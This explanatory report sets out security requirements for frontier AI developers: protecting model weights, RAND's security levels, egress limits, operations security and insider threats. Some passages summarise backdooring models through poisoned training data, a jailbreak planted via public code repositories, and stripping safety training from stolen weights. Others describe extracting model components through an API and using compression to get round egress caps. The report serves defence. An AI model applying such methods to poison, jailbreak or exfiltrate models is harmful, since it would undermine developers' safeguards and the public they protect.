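# Information security, operations security and cybersecurity requirements for frontier AI developers

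## What has to be protected, and the three kinds of security

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the highest capability of their time. Training turns a very large body of text, code and images into a file of numbers, called the model weights, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. Criminals, commercial rivals and foreign intelligence services therefore have reasons to break into these companies, and they might try to steal other things besides the weights.

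Security specialists divide the harm an intruder can do into three kinds. Confidentiality fails when someone reads or copies data without permission, integrity fails when someone alters data or a system without permission, and availability fails when the owner cannot use them when needed. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives one example of each for frontier AI: theft of the weights, a model backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates), and an attack that floods a data centre with traffic until it stops responding.

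### The assets

A developer holds roughly six kinds of asset worth attacking, and theft, tampering and loss of service do different damage to each.

| Asset | Theft | Tampering | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The thief runs the model with no monitoring or limits | The model serves the intruder's ends, always or on a trigger | The developer restores a backup or, lacking one, trains again |
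| Algorithmic insights (techniques and design know-how) | A rival builds better models from the same hardware | False results send research down the wrong path | Work stalls when records vanish or the few who understand a method leave |
| Source code | The thief learns both the techniques and the flaws in the software | A hidden change runs on every machine that uses the code | Training and releases stop |
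| Training data | Rivals get curated data, and private records may leak | Poisoned examples plant a bias or a backdoor | The next training run waits |
| Credentials and keys | The thief passes for an employee and decrypts stored files | The intruder grants himself new rights | Staff cannot log in, and encrypted weights become unreadable |
| Training and serving clusters | The intruder runs his own jobs on the developer's chips | Altered settings corrupt a run or open a way to the weights | Training halts and customers get no answers |

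Most of the public work starts from the top left-hand cell. The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, chose the weights because they combine the computing power, data and techniques that make a model expensive. A thief who has the weights needs only the hardware to run the model and its architecture, which is the arrangement of the model's parts that engineers fix before training. The structure of the weights may itself reveal the architecture. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group working on the strictest level of protection, warns in the talk *Security* that a thief can also remove the safety training that the developer put in before release.

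*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and know-how that materially improve an AI system. Some apply before or during initial training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others apply afterwards, such as training the model on people's judgements of its answers, and some make a finished model cheaper to run. These insights matter because they let developers get more from the same hardware. Among language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. An insight may amount to a few sentences or to tens of thousands of lines of code, so "insights" and "source code" are hard to separate in practice.

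For training data, the main danger is tampering rather than theft. Much of the data comes from public sources, where a rival can often collect it and a saboteur can plant material. Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage but may miss subversion. They cite an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic used just 250 malicious documents to put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed was about the same at each size tested. Frontier models are far larger, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation, though a worrying one. Banerjee and Aarne also report that in 2025 a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" planted text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on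 it, and users could then get past the model's safeguards.

Credentials and keys have little value of their own, so attackers want them for the access they give. An outage in the clusters, by contrast, costs revenue within the hour, and Banerjee and Aarne conclude that market incentives already protect availability well. That seems right for the servers used by paying customers, but less obviously right for a training cluster when two companies or two countries are nearly level in a race. Thiergart worries that a developer that loses days or weeks to sabotage at such a time might never catch up.

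### The path of the weights

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file) take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. One terabyte fits on a portable drive. It is eight trillion bits, so a connection that carries one billion bits per second would transfer it in a little over two hours. A transfer of that size is easy to notice on a closely monitored network, and RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defence. Size doesn't protect the architecture in the same way, because an engineer can memorise it.

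Training produces the weights in a cluster, a data centre full of specialised chips that each hold only part of the model in memory. The training software periodically saves the current state to disk so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. These checkpoints accumulate over a long run, and the late ones are nearly as good as the finished model. They are accessible to the engineers who run the job, the administrators of the storage system and, where the developer rents its machines, perhaps some of the cloud provider's staff.

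The finished weights then go into long-term storage, with backups. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers, recommends encrypting the weights and their backups in storage and whenever they move between machines. A stolen backup is useless without the key, so attackers have reason to target the people and systems that hold keys.

Next, research teams load the model to test it and to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each fine-tuned version may be another complete file, as valuable to a thief as the original. Many people work at this stage, and they want few obstacles. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected the companies to end this practice. Outside testers may also need access, and the Forum advises developers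 to set clear written limits on what they may do.

The weights are also on the servers that run the model for the developer's own staff and, through an application programming interface (API), for the public. Serving millions of users takes many sets of chips, usually in several data centres, and every set needs the full weights in memory. Members of the public never receive the weights, but they do get the model's answers, sometimes with the probabilities it assigned to each word, and can sometimes fine-tune a version that stays on the developer's machines. A rival can still copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The engineers who maintain the serving software have much more direct access to the weights than any user does. In the last of the five environments on RAND's list, a separate organisation runs the model on its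 own premises, so the developer does not control the building that holds a full copy of the weights.

An attacker needs only one of these copies. RAND warns that a less secure duplicate undoes an otherwise comprehensive defence. The experts it interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some held that nobody can secure the weights unless the number falls to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Most work with a model doesn't require the file itself, which resolves part of the disagreement. A researcher can query a model, and often fine-tune it, through software that doesn't release the weights.

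### Three definitions

The official definitions of the three kinds of security overlap a good deal. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes much of the world's standard security guidance, includes them in its glossary. It defines *information security*, in wording taken from US law, as the protection of information and information systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, in order to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. This definition also covers information outside computers, such as a printed design document or what a researcher tells a friend.

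NIST defines cybersecurity as preventing damage to, protecting and restoring computers and electronic communications, including the information they contain. The definition adds two aims to the usual three: authentication, which means confirming that a person or machine is the one it claims to be, and non-repudiation, which means that the author of a message or command cannot later deny it. Information security also covers information systems, so the two fields share most of their daily work. They differ in that information security extends to paper documents and conversations, and cybersecurity to attacks that wreck equipment, such as a cooling system, without touching any files.

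Operations security, or opsec, comes from the military and is the least familiar of the three to technology companies. NIST's *operations security (OPSEC)* entry describes a process for denying adversaries information about capabilities and intentions. Unlike the other two, opsec focuses on "generally unclassified evidence" of sensitive work, which may be exposed even when the secret itself is protected.

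### The opsec process

The process has five steps. Imagine a developer preparing the largest training run in its history.

Operations security begins by identifying critical information, the few facts an adversary would need. The *operations security* page on AcqNotes, a reference site about US defence procurement, contrasts this with trying to protect everything sensitive. For a training run, the list might be short: the start date, the cluster's size, one new training method and the names of the dozen people who understand it.

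The next step is to analyse threats by asking who wants these facts and how they could collect them. A rival company can read job adverts and hire people away. An intelligence service can do the same, and can also tap communications, send its own candidate to a job interview or befriend an engineer at a conference.

To analyse vulnerabilities, the company's staff look at their own work from the outside and write down whatever an observer could see. The military calls each such trace an indicator, and DoD (2012), the US Defense Department's directive on the subject, makes finding and reducing indicators the purpose of the process. Our developer might find a planning application for a new substation, a run of adverts for one rare speciality, and a well-known researcher who has stopped publishing. Some indicators are technical. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders may partly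 infer a new model's architecture from its published test scores, or from its answers and how quickly they arrive. Each indicator reveals little by itself, and the danger is that someone will combine them. NIST's longer definition concerns clues that an adversary could piece together *in time to be useful*, so a fact that the company will announce next month needs protection only until then.

The fourth step assesses risk: how likely an adversary is to draw the conclusion, how much harm would follow, and what prevention would cost. Our developer cannot hide the planning application, because it is a public record, but it can reword the adverts for almost nothing. It will accept some indicators, because the aim is only to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The developer applies countermeasures only after this assessment. These could include vaguer adverts, a review of slides before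 conference talks, and a rule about where staff may discuss the run.

NORAD and USNORTHCOM, the military commands that defend North America, explicitly class opsec as an operations function, not a security function. This classification determines who does the work. A security team can't run the process alone, because recruiters write the job adverts and researchers give the talks.

### One training recipe, three kinds of protection

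One asset to protect is the recipe for training a model, which includes the choice and order of data, the settings and the tricks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that this kind of recipe exists at once as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief can go after whichever is easiest to steal.

Cybersecurity protects the code. Good access controls and monitoring will detect an intruder who steals an engineer's password and starts to download the repository, but not a page left on a printer or an engineer who explains the method to a former colleague over dinner.

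Information security also covers printed documents and conversations over dinner. The company can decide who may know the recipe, mark the documents, shred the printouts and divide the method so that few people hold all of it (compartmentalisation). But these rules only protect information that someone has recognised as sensitive. A job advert isn't marked secret, yet a rival who reads it next to a table of test results may work out the method without ever seeing a protected document. Opsec aims to prevent such inferences. It does very little against an intruder with a stolen password, who can read the recipe directly.

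The three kinds of security also meet in ordinary situations. Suppose a researcher opens the recipe on his laptop on the morning train. Disk encryption protects the file if he leaves the laptop behind. A handling rule determines whether the file should have left the office. An opsec review might have revealed that he works on the same train every day, where whoever sits behind him can see his screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include that last risk in their list of 44 ways to steal an insight, along with bribery, extortion, seduction and planting a false job candidate. A company that invests only in cybersecurity remains exposed to many of the 44.

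### Attackers and security levels

Calling a system secure means little without specifying which attackers it is secure against. The field now commonly uses RAND's classification, which sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level for model weights, SL1 to SL5.

| Class | Roughly equivalent to | Level | A system that |
|---|---|---|---|
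| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | can likely stop most opportunistic professional attacks |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | can likely stop crime syndicates or insiders |
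| OC4, standard operations of leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists in varied fields, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 | can likely stop most such operations |
| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The budget grows a millionfold from the first row to the last. Each class describes an operation rather than the organisation behind it, so one intelligence agency may run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. The top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Insiders have far less money and far more access than criminal gangs, but RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against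 either takes a comparable investment. RAND says that SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop their attackers, but for SL5 it says only that this can plausibly be claimed.

Each level describes a result, and RAND lists the controls it expects to produce that result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a matching scale for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5, using the same five attackers.

### Where opinions divide

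People who agree on what to protect and what to call it can still disagree about what a developer should do. Some would match the defence to the attacker and strengthen it as models become more dangerous. Others think this approach focuses too much on model weights, and would guard staff and ideas just as strictly. A third group would let each developer set its own requirements because it knows its own systems best. Some want companies to prepare now for attack by a state, since secure buildings and hardware take years to put in place. Others want the law to set the standard, since the public would suffer much of the harm from a theft. Critics of nearly all these positions think that very strict security would slow research and do more harm than good.

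Much of the dispute is about facts. If developers are already close to stopping organised criminals and insiders, the case for outside pressure is weaker. If AI systems make attacks cheaper faster than they improve defences, a level of security that is enough this year may not be enough next year. Everyone's assessment also depends on what a thief would gain, which is determined by how long a stolen model would stay ahead of those the thief could build or download, and whether the thief has the hardware to run it.

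## Matching the defence to the attacker

Many security specialists want a developer to decide which attacker it must be able to stop before it chooses any defences. A password rule that keeps out an amateur, for example, does little against an intelligence service that can plant an employee in the company. A developer that chooses to defend against criminal gangs should put in place every control that experts expect it to need against them, and admit that a determined state would probably still get in. Defending against a state requires a different and far more expensive set of controls. In ordinary business practice, by contrast, a company shows its customers a certificate that is not tied to any particular attacker.

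### What general standards certify

American business customers commonly ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report. The US accountancy profession runs this scheme, in which an independent auditor compares a company's controls with published criteria. The fuller version also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. Each company chooses its own controls, so two companies with clean reports may have defences of very different strength.

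ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The certifier checks that the company has a working procedure for finding its risks, choosing controls, assigning responsibility for them and reviewing the results. Management decides how much risk to accept, so a certified company can still be breached by a capable intruder. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of specific controls for US federal systems, and it has no certificate of its own. Agencies start from a low, moderate or high baseline set of controls, depending on how much damage a breach would do, and adjust it to their circumstances.

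The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from a US think tank, assesses how well these and several related standards fit one kind of site: a data centre that a single company owns and uses only to train frontier models. According to the analysis, the standards work well in the settings they were written for, and many of their controls also apply to AI, but they were not designed for AI training. Operators must therefore either treat a training cluster as an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls, and outsiders have no consistent basis for judging the result.

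The largest mismatch is in network traffic. Conventional defences inspect data as it enters or leaves the network, and divide the network into segments with checkpoints between them. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips, which continuously exchange enormous volumes of data. Conventional inspection equipment can't keep up, and some of these networks have nowhere to install it. An intruder who is already inside therefore faces fewer obstacles than in a bank's network.

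Administrators manage the servers through a separate network. Each server has a small controller that lets them restart it or replace its firmware remotely. An attacker who takes over this network can spread from one machine to the whole cluster, so the Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to isolate it and give it their highest level of protection. The cluster also depends on chips, network cards and firmware from a handful of suppliers, which leaves buyers with little bargaining power.

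The existing standards also don't adequately cover the protection of checkpoints, which are both backups and portable copies of the model. Responding to an attack is different too, because a company that isolates part of a training cluster may lose days of very expensive computing, while an office can disconnect an infected laptop and carry on. Except at classified sites, the standards seldom deal with emanations, which are the electrical, radio and acoustic signals that equipment gives off and a spy can record.

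The proposed remedy is a control overlay that would start from the SP 800-53 high baseline, keep what works, and specify what has to change for AI clusters. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is doing similar work. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how a company that trains models can apply a set of AI-specific controls in 18 domains.

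An overlay helps a company protect the right things, but the company must still decide how strong the protection has to be. According to RAND, general frameworks have moved from fixed levels to letting each organisation define its own requirements. Without a common standard, organisations can reach very different ideas of what robust security is. That may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but it is harder to justify when a theft would also harm people who had no say in the decision.

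### How RAND built its levels

The 2024 study behind SL1 to SL5 rests mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers also searched academic papers, official guidance and press reports for real attacks.

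They used this material to compile a list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a way for an attacker to get closer to the weights. The researchers included a vector if they found a real case, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

| Category (number of vectors) | A real case |
|---|---|
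| Running unauthorised code (4) | Intruders at LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer; the fix was over two years old |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | A hacker entered Uber in 2022 with messages tailored to its staff, and talked his way past the two-step login |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Intruders at DigiNotar, which vouched for the identity of websites, issued false certificates and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians |
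| Bypassing the primary security system (3) | A thief took a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept records on 17.5 million people |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Researchers recovered one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, through the ordinary API |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks (3) | ESET, a security firm, identified 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach computers cut off from other networks |
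| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Attackers posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Hackers reached the financial data of 110 million customers of the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence (5) | Cuba recruited Ana Montes, who opposed US policy in Central America, and she spied inside US intelligence for well over a decade |

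Only one of these nine categories involves an AI model, and most of the ways to steal weights could also be used to steal other things. A strong defence against one category does not protect a company against the other eight.

The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, from a chance of up to 20% for a 1 to more than 80% for a 5. Five of the 38 rows show how much the pattern varies.

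| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Deliberate backdoors in access control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Candidate placement means training someone to win a sensitive job at the target company. Amateurs and criminal gangs have less than a 20% chance of succeeding at this, while the strongest states have a more than 80% chance in their highest-priority operations. Tricking an employee works about half the time, even for amateurs.

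Each figure gives the chance that one operation using one vector succeeds against an average technology company whose security is at SL1. Success means a real step towards the weights, not necessarily possession of them, so these figures are not the chance of losing the weights. More attempts raise the total risk. If each operation had a 20% chance of success and the operations were independent, the probability of at least one success in ten operations would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

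The researchers used the scores to assign most of the controls to security levels. A defence against an attack vector belongs to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for that vector. Candidate placement, for example, scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, so by this rule a company needs specific defences against it only from SL4 upwards. The researchers then revised the lists with the experts, partly to add backup layers that no single vector would justify.

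### The controls from SL1 to SL4

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. A small software company can meet most of SL1's requirements by using a large cloud provider and switching on the standard protections. SL2 consists mainly of established good practice, applied everywhere. It doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 requires access to the weights to go through special software, and SL4 requires changes to the hardware and the building.

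| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Encrypted, mostly in cloud data centres | On servers only, never on laptops | In a few central locations; researchers can't add more | In separate set-ups with a physical limit on outgoing data |
| Login to sensitive systems | Password plus text message or app | Hardware security key | Permissions expire and need renewal | The network also checks each device automatically |
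| Security updates on staff devices | Within two weeks | Within seven days | Within two days if critical | Within two days if critical |
| Outside testing | None required | Accredited outside firm | Elite team with the code and an employee's credentials | Team with a record against foreign intelligence services |
| Security staff | Possibly one person | Qualified team on call day and night | 24 people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger | About 100 people |
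| Independent layers of defence | None required | None required | Two | Four |

**Few copies, in monitored systems.** A security team can't protect a copy of the weights if it doesn't know the copy exists. At SL2 the company either prevents stray copies or regularly searches its network for them, and it records every access in a log that nobody can edit. At SL3 the company keeps the copies in a few central places, on machines used for nothing else. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each new copy of the full weights, for example when the company sets up a new data centre.

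**Hardened interfaces.** The most important change at SL3 is that even authorised staff can no longer open the file. They work with the model through software that makes copying difficult. The benchmark lists three ways to build this software.

One defence is to allow access to the model only through a short list of functions that the security team has examined. A function for ordinary use accepts text and returns text. Fine-tuning needs two functions. The first runs the model forwards and returns the results of its last layer. The second runs it backwards, taking in corrections for that layer and returning corrections for the input. Designing such functions safely is harder than it looks. Even if a function returns only a single weight on request, an attacker could copy a whole model by calling it a trillion times.

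A more flexible arrangement lets researchers run any code they like on a closed machine, but limits how much data can come out. The third option is a room with no network connection, where researchers can use the weights however they like but can't bring in or take out any electronic device. They can leave only with what they remember or write on paper, which is very little compared with a terabyte.

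All three inconvenience researchers. RAND admits that many existing workflows meet none of them, including those that use popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), because the software needs full access to the weights. A developer that adopted SL3 would have to rebuild those tools or move the people who use them into the isolated room.

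The SL3 benchmark lets a developer authorise up to 100 people to use the machines with limited output, 50 to work in the isolated environment and 20 to make copies. These numbers look like a compromise in the experts' dispute over access. They also set lower limits for groups whose members could do more harm, which a single company-wide limit would not do.

**Two-person approval.** At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, so that one dishonest engineer, or an outsider who has taken over that engineer's account, can't quietly weaken the software that guards the weights. Many code systems have an emergency option that skips the review, but the SL3 benchmark rules out any such bypass. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so that an attacker who controls two employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight, before anyone else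 sees it.

**Independent layers.** Capable attackers often hold zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Each sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and a flaw that a professional finds typically stays unknown to others for about five years. Any one defence may therefore fail without warning. The security team maintains two layers at SL3 and four at SL4, each of which should hold even if the others fail. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the system. If an attacker had a 30% chance of getting through each layer and the layers failed independently, the attacker would get through two layers 9% of the time and four less than 1%. In reality the layers may share an operating system or an administrator, so the true figures would be higher.

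Encryption usually protects model weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them, and an administrator or intruder on the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights and running the model inside a sealed area of the processor. The sealed area generates the encryption key and never releases it, runs only code that the company has audited and signed, and returns only the model's answer.

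The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, though, the technology was not ready for production on AI chips, and the available versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. SL4 requires that protection too, so RAND listed the control with the words "when available".

**Outside red teams.** A red team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. At SL3, the company gives a well-funded outside team the design documents, the source code and an employee's login, so that the team can also act as a dishonest insider. At SL4, the company also places a program next to the weights that constantly tries to copy itself out and contact the internet. If the program gets through, the isolation has failed. Such leaks are common even in networks that governments believe are sealed. One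 expert told the researchers that some classified networks have about 300 unintended communications a year.

SL4 also affects the rest of the company. The security team can veto product decisions, investors are vetted, and phones stay outside the protected area. Staff may run only approved software, and popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the review because they depend on so much other code. The researchers doubted that any standard cloud service could meet the storage requirements. In 2024 they considered SL5, which is stricter still, impossible to achieve, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

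### What a slow connection buys

Weights are much larger than most secrets, so developers can slow their theft with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. The time a thief needs is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the connection in bits per second. A terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to leave at one gigabit per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second.

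With a limit on transfer speed, a theft of data that would have finished overnight takes three months, and the intruder has to go unnoticed throughout. During that time the security team may spot the traffic, the company may replace the stolen password, or a routine update may remove the intruder's software. The limit works even when the defenders don't know how the intruder got in. At SL4 it has to be physical, such as a cable that cannot carry data any faster, because an intruder with administrator rights could raise a limit set in software.

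The SL3 and SL4 benchmarks set caps well below one megabit per second. They express each cap as a share of the file's size, for example 1% per year for researchers' machines at SL3 and 5% per year across all outgoing connections at SL4. However, a thief doesn't need the whole file. The table shows a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each, the same model compressed to four bits per parameter, and a quarter of the compressed version.

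| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (1 TB) | Four-bit version (500 GB) | A quarter of that (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 50 GB per year (5%) | 20 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 GB per year (1%) | 100 years | 50 years | 12.5 years |

Compression is the most obvious way round the limit. Models still perform reasonably well at four bits per parameter. Many are also built from separate groups of parameters, or "experts", and use only some of them for any given word, so a thief might get dangerous abilities from a fraction of the file. For these reasons RAND tells companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. On that assumption, a thief limited to one megabit per second would need only a little over nine days, and skilled state intruders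 often stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. The stricter caps protect better, since defenders have two and a half years even in the last column.

A thief can also use many connections or user accounts at once, so the limit has to apply to their combined output as well as to each one. In the benchmark's own examples, the individual limits add up to far more than the proposed total. The examples suggest that each approved researcher might receive one gigabyte of output a month, with no more than about 50 such accounts. At that rate, one account would take some 42 years to remove the four-bit version, but fifty together would take ten months. Those fifty would remove 600 gigabytes a year, while the same passage proposes a total limit of 1%, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. An intruder is unlikely to control all fifty accounts, but a company that copied the examples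 without checking the combined output would get much less protection than it expected.

A network cap does not stop someone from carrying data out on a drive, so the SL4 benchmark combines the cap with guards, a ban on personal devices, and USB ports that are glued shut or removed. The cap also does not protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send at one megabit per second, and a thief who has the key needs only an encrypted copy of the weights from somewhere less well protected, such as a backup.

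The experts disagreed sharply over egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. Much depends on which machines they had in mind. A training cluster has little reason to send out anything large except the finished model, which can leave by a special procedure. A cluster that serves the public sends out text all day. The benchmark's cap of 50 gigabytes a year allows about 1,600 bytes per second, or roughly 400 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), enough for ten users at 40 tokens a second each. Compressing the text would allow a few times as many users, and a company can apply the cap to each set of machines instead of a whole data centre, but a service with millions of users would still far exceed it. Egress limits therefore look like a strong defence for training and research,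 but a poor one for public services unless the company sets them much higher and accepts weaker protection there.

### How far to trust the levels

The researchers acknowledge that the feasibility scores are judgements. The scores are not mathematical averages, because some experts gave numbers, others gave ranges and others gave only comments. The researchers describe the result as a "center of mass" of opinion. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought wrong. The number of vectors that only states can use is also inconsistent, given as eight in the main text and about a dozen in the summary.

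Readers should have more confidence in the scores for some attackers than for others. The experts largely agreed about what amateurs, professionals and gangs can do, and about ordinary digital break-ins, but much less about states, and about spies, supply chains and physical entry. On whether someone could reconstruct a model's weights from its answers alone, opinions ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". The scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND noted that the nature of all five AI-specific attack vectors could change very rapidly.

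If the scores are wrong, they are probably too low for states. Several national security experts said that the great majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, so a count of known cases will miss most of them. This argument is reasonable, but nobody outside national security agencies can check it.

The same doubt applies to the lists of controls. The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed only modestly on SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 controls would already stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The study includes no trial in which a red team of the relevant strength attacked a system built to one of the benchmarks. Long experience across many industries supports the claim that an SL2 system stops most opportunists,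 but the claim that an SL4 system stops most state operations is closer to an informed hypothesis.

RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. Its matching scale for algorithmic insights is also descriptive rather than prescriptive. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND publication on AI systems in general, is not meant to replace compliance frameworks either. A developer may skip a listed control and get the same protection another way, or implement every control but do half of them badly. A company that says it is "at SL3" is making a claim about which attackers would fail, and a completed checklist is only part of the evidence for it.

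The SL3 and SL4 benchmarks incorporate general security standards, so a developer that already meets those standards has some of the required measures in place. SL3 includes the measures in SP 800-171, NIST's rules for contractors that handle sensitive government information, and SL4 includes those of FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's programme for cloud services.

Choosing which attacker to defend against is harder, because the levels only link controls to likely results. Someone still has to decide what result a particular model requires. Developers have begun to base that decision on what the model can do. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company introduced stricter protection for its model weights with Claude Opus 4, because it expected its coming models to be more likely to need it. But a model's abilities determine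 only how bad a theft would be. Who will try to steal it depends on the attackers' priorities, which they don't disclose. Those priorities can also change quickly, so a state that runs a routine operation against a developer this year may assign a thousand people to it next year.

The line between the classes is also unclear for insiders. SL3 should stop them, but the experts had in mind someone like a disgruntled researcher acting with his own modest means. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service trained and placed has the same access, plus professional support and patience, so under the scoring rule he falls under SL4. A company that has reached SL3 may believe it has dealt with insiders while remaining vulnerable to those who could do the most harm.

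Even so, the approach is no worse than its rivals at the lower levels. A developer with no attacker in mind cannot tell whether it has spent too little or too much, and the SL2 and SL3 lists give it a detailed starting point. RAND recommends finishing one level properly before paying for the next, since costs rise steeply. The exception is a developer that must climb several levels within a few years. Some of the higher controls take that long to build, so it has to start on them while still completing the lower ones.

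## Guarding people and ideas as strictly as weights

The security levels SL1 to SL5 are meant to protect model weights. Some people think a developer's greater weakness is its staff, because they also know how to train the next model. They explain their methods in meetings, write them down in chat channels and take the knowledge home with them. If a developer secures its servers but neglects these risks, a competent spy will target the staff instead. On this view, operations security deserves the same rank as cybersecurity, with its own budget and a say in how researchers work, travel and publish.

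Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, was an early proponent of this view. His *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017 and made public in 2022, lists what a project needs to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) responsibly. Two of the six items are about secrecy. Adequate opsec requires screening everyone on the project as if for a government clearance, running the code in a guarded room with no outside connection, and protecting the work well enough that a major government could not quietly steal it without unusual effort. Adequate "research closure" requires everyone on the project to agree to keep ideas inside it, and managers to limit information to the people who need it. Yudkowsky doubted that a project should go further. He expected an attempt at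 military-grade security to do more harm than good, partly because a body able to provide it would be hard to trust with the project.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo entitled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The memo warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That rather supports the memo's warning, since it implies that details worth stealing were in channels every employee could read.

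### Why a slow connection does not protect an idea

An egress limit works because the weights are large. The SL3 cap for researchers' machines, 10 gigabytes a year for a one-terabyte model, allows an average of about 317 bytes per second. The table shows how long a thief would need to steal other things under the same cap. It assumes six bytes per word, 40 bytes per line of code, and speech compressed to 16,000 bits per second.

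| What the thief takes | Approximate size | Time under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph of about 160 words | 1 kilobyte | 3 seconds |
| A transcript of a one-hour meeting | 54 kilobytes | 3 minutes |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 megabytes | Under 2 hours |
| A sound recording of the same meeting | 7 megabytes | 6 hours |
| The weights | 1 terabyte | 100 years |

The company would have to cut its network transfer cap to ten bytes a year for the paragraph to take as long to transfer out as the weights, and nobody could work on such a network. Even then, an employee could remember the paragraph and repeat it to someone outside.

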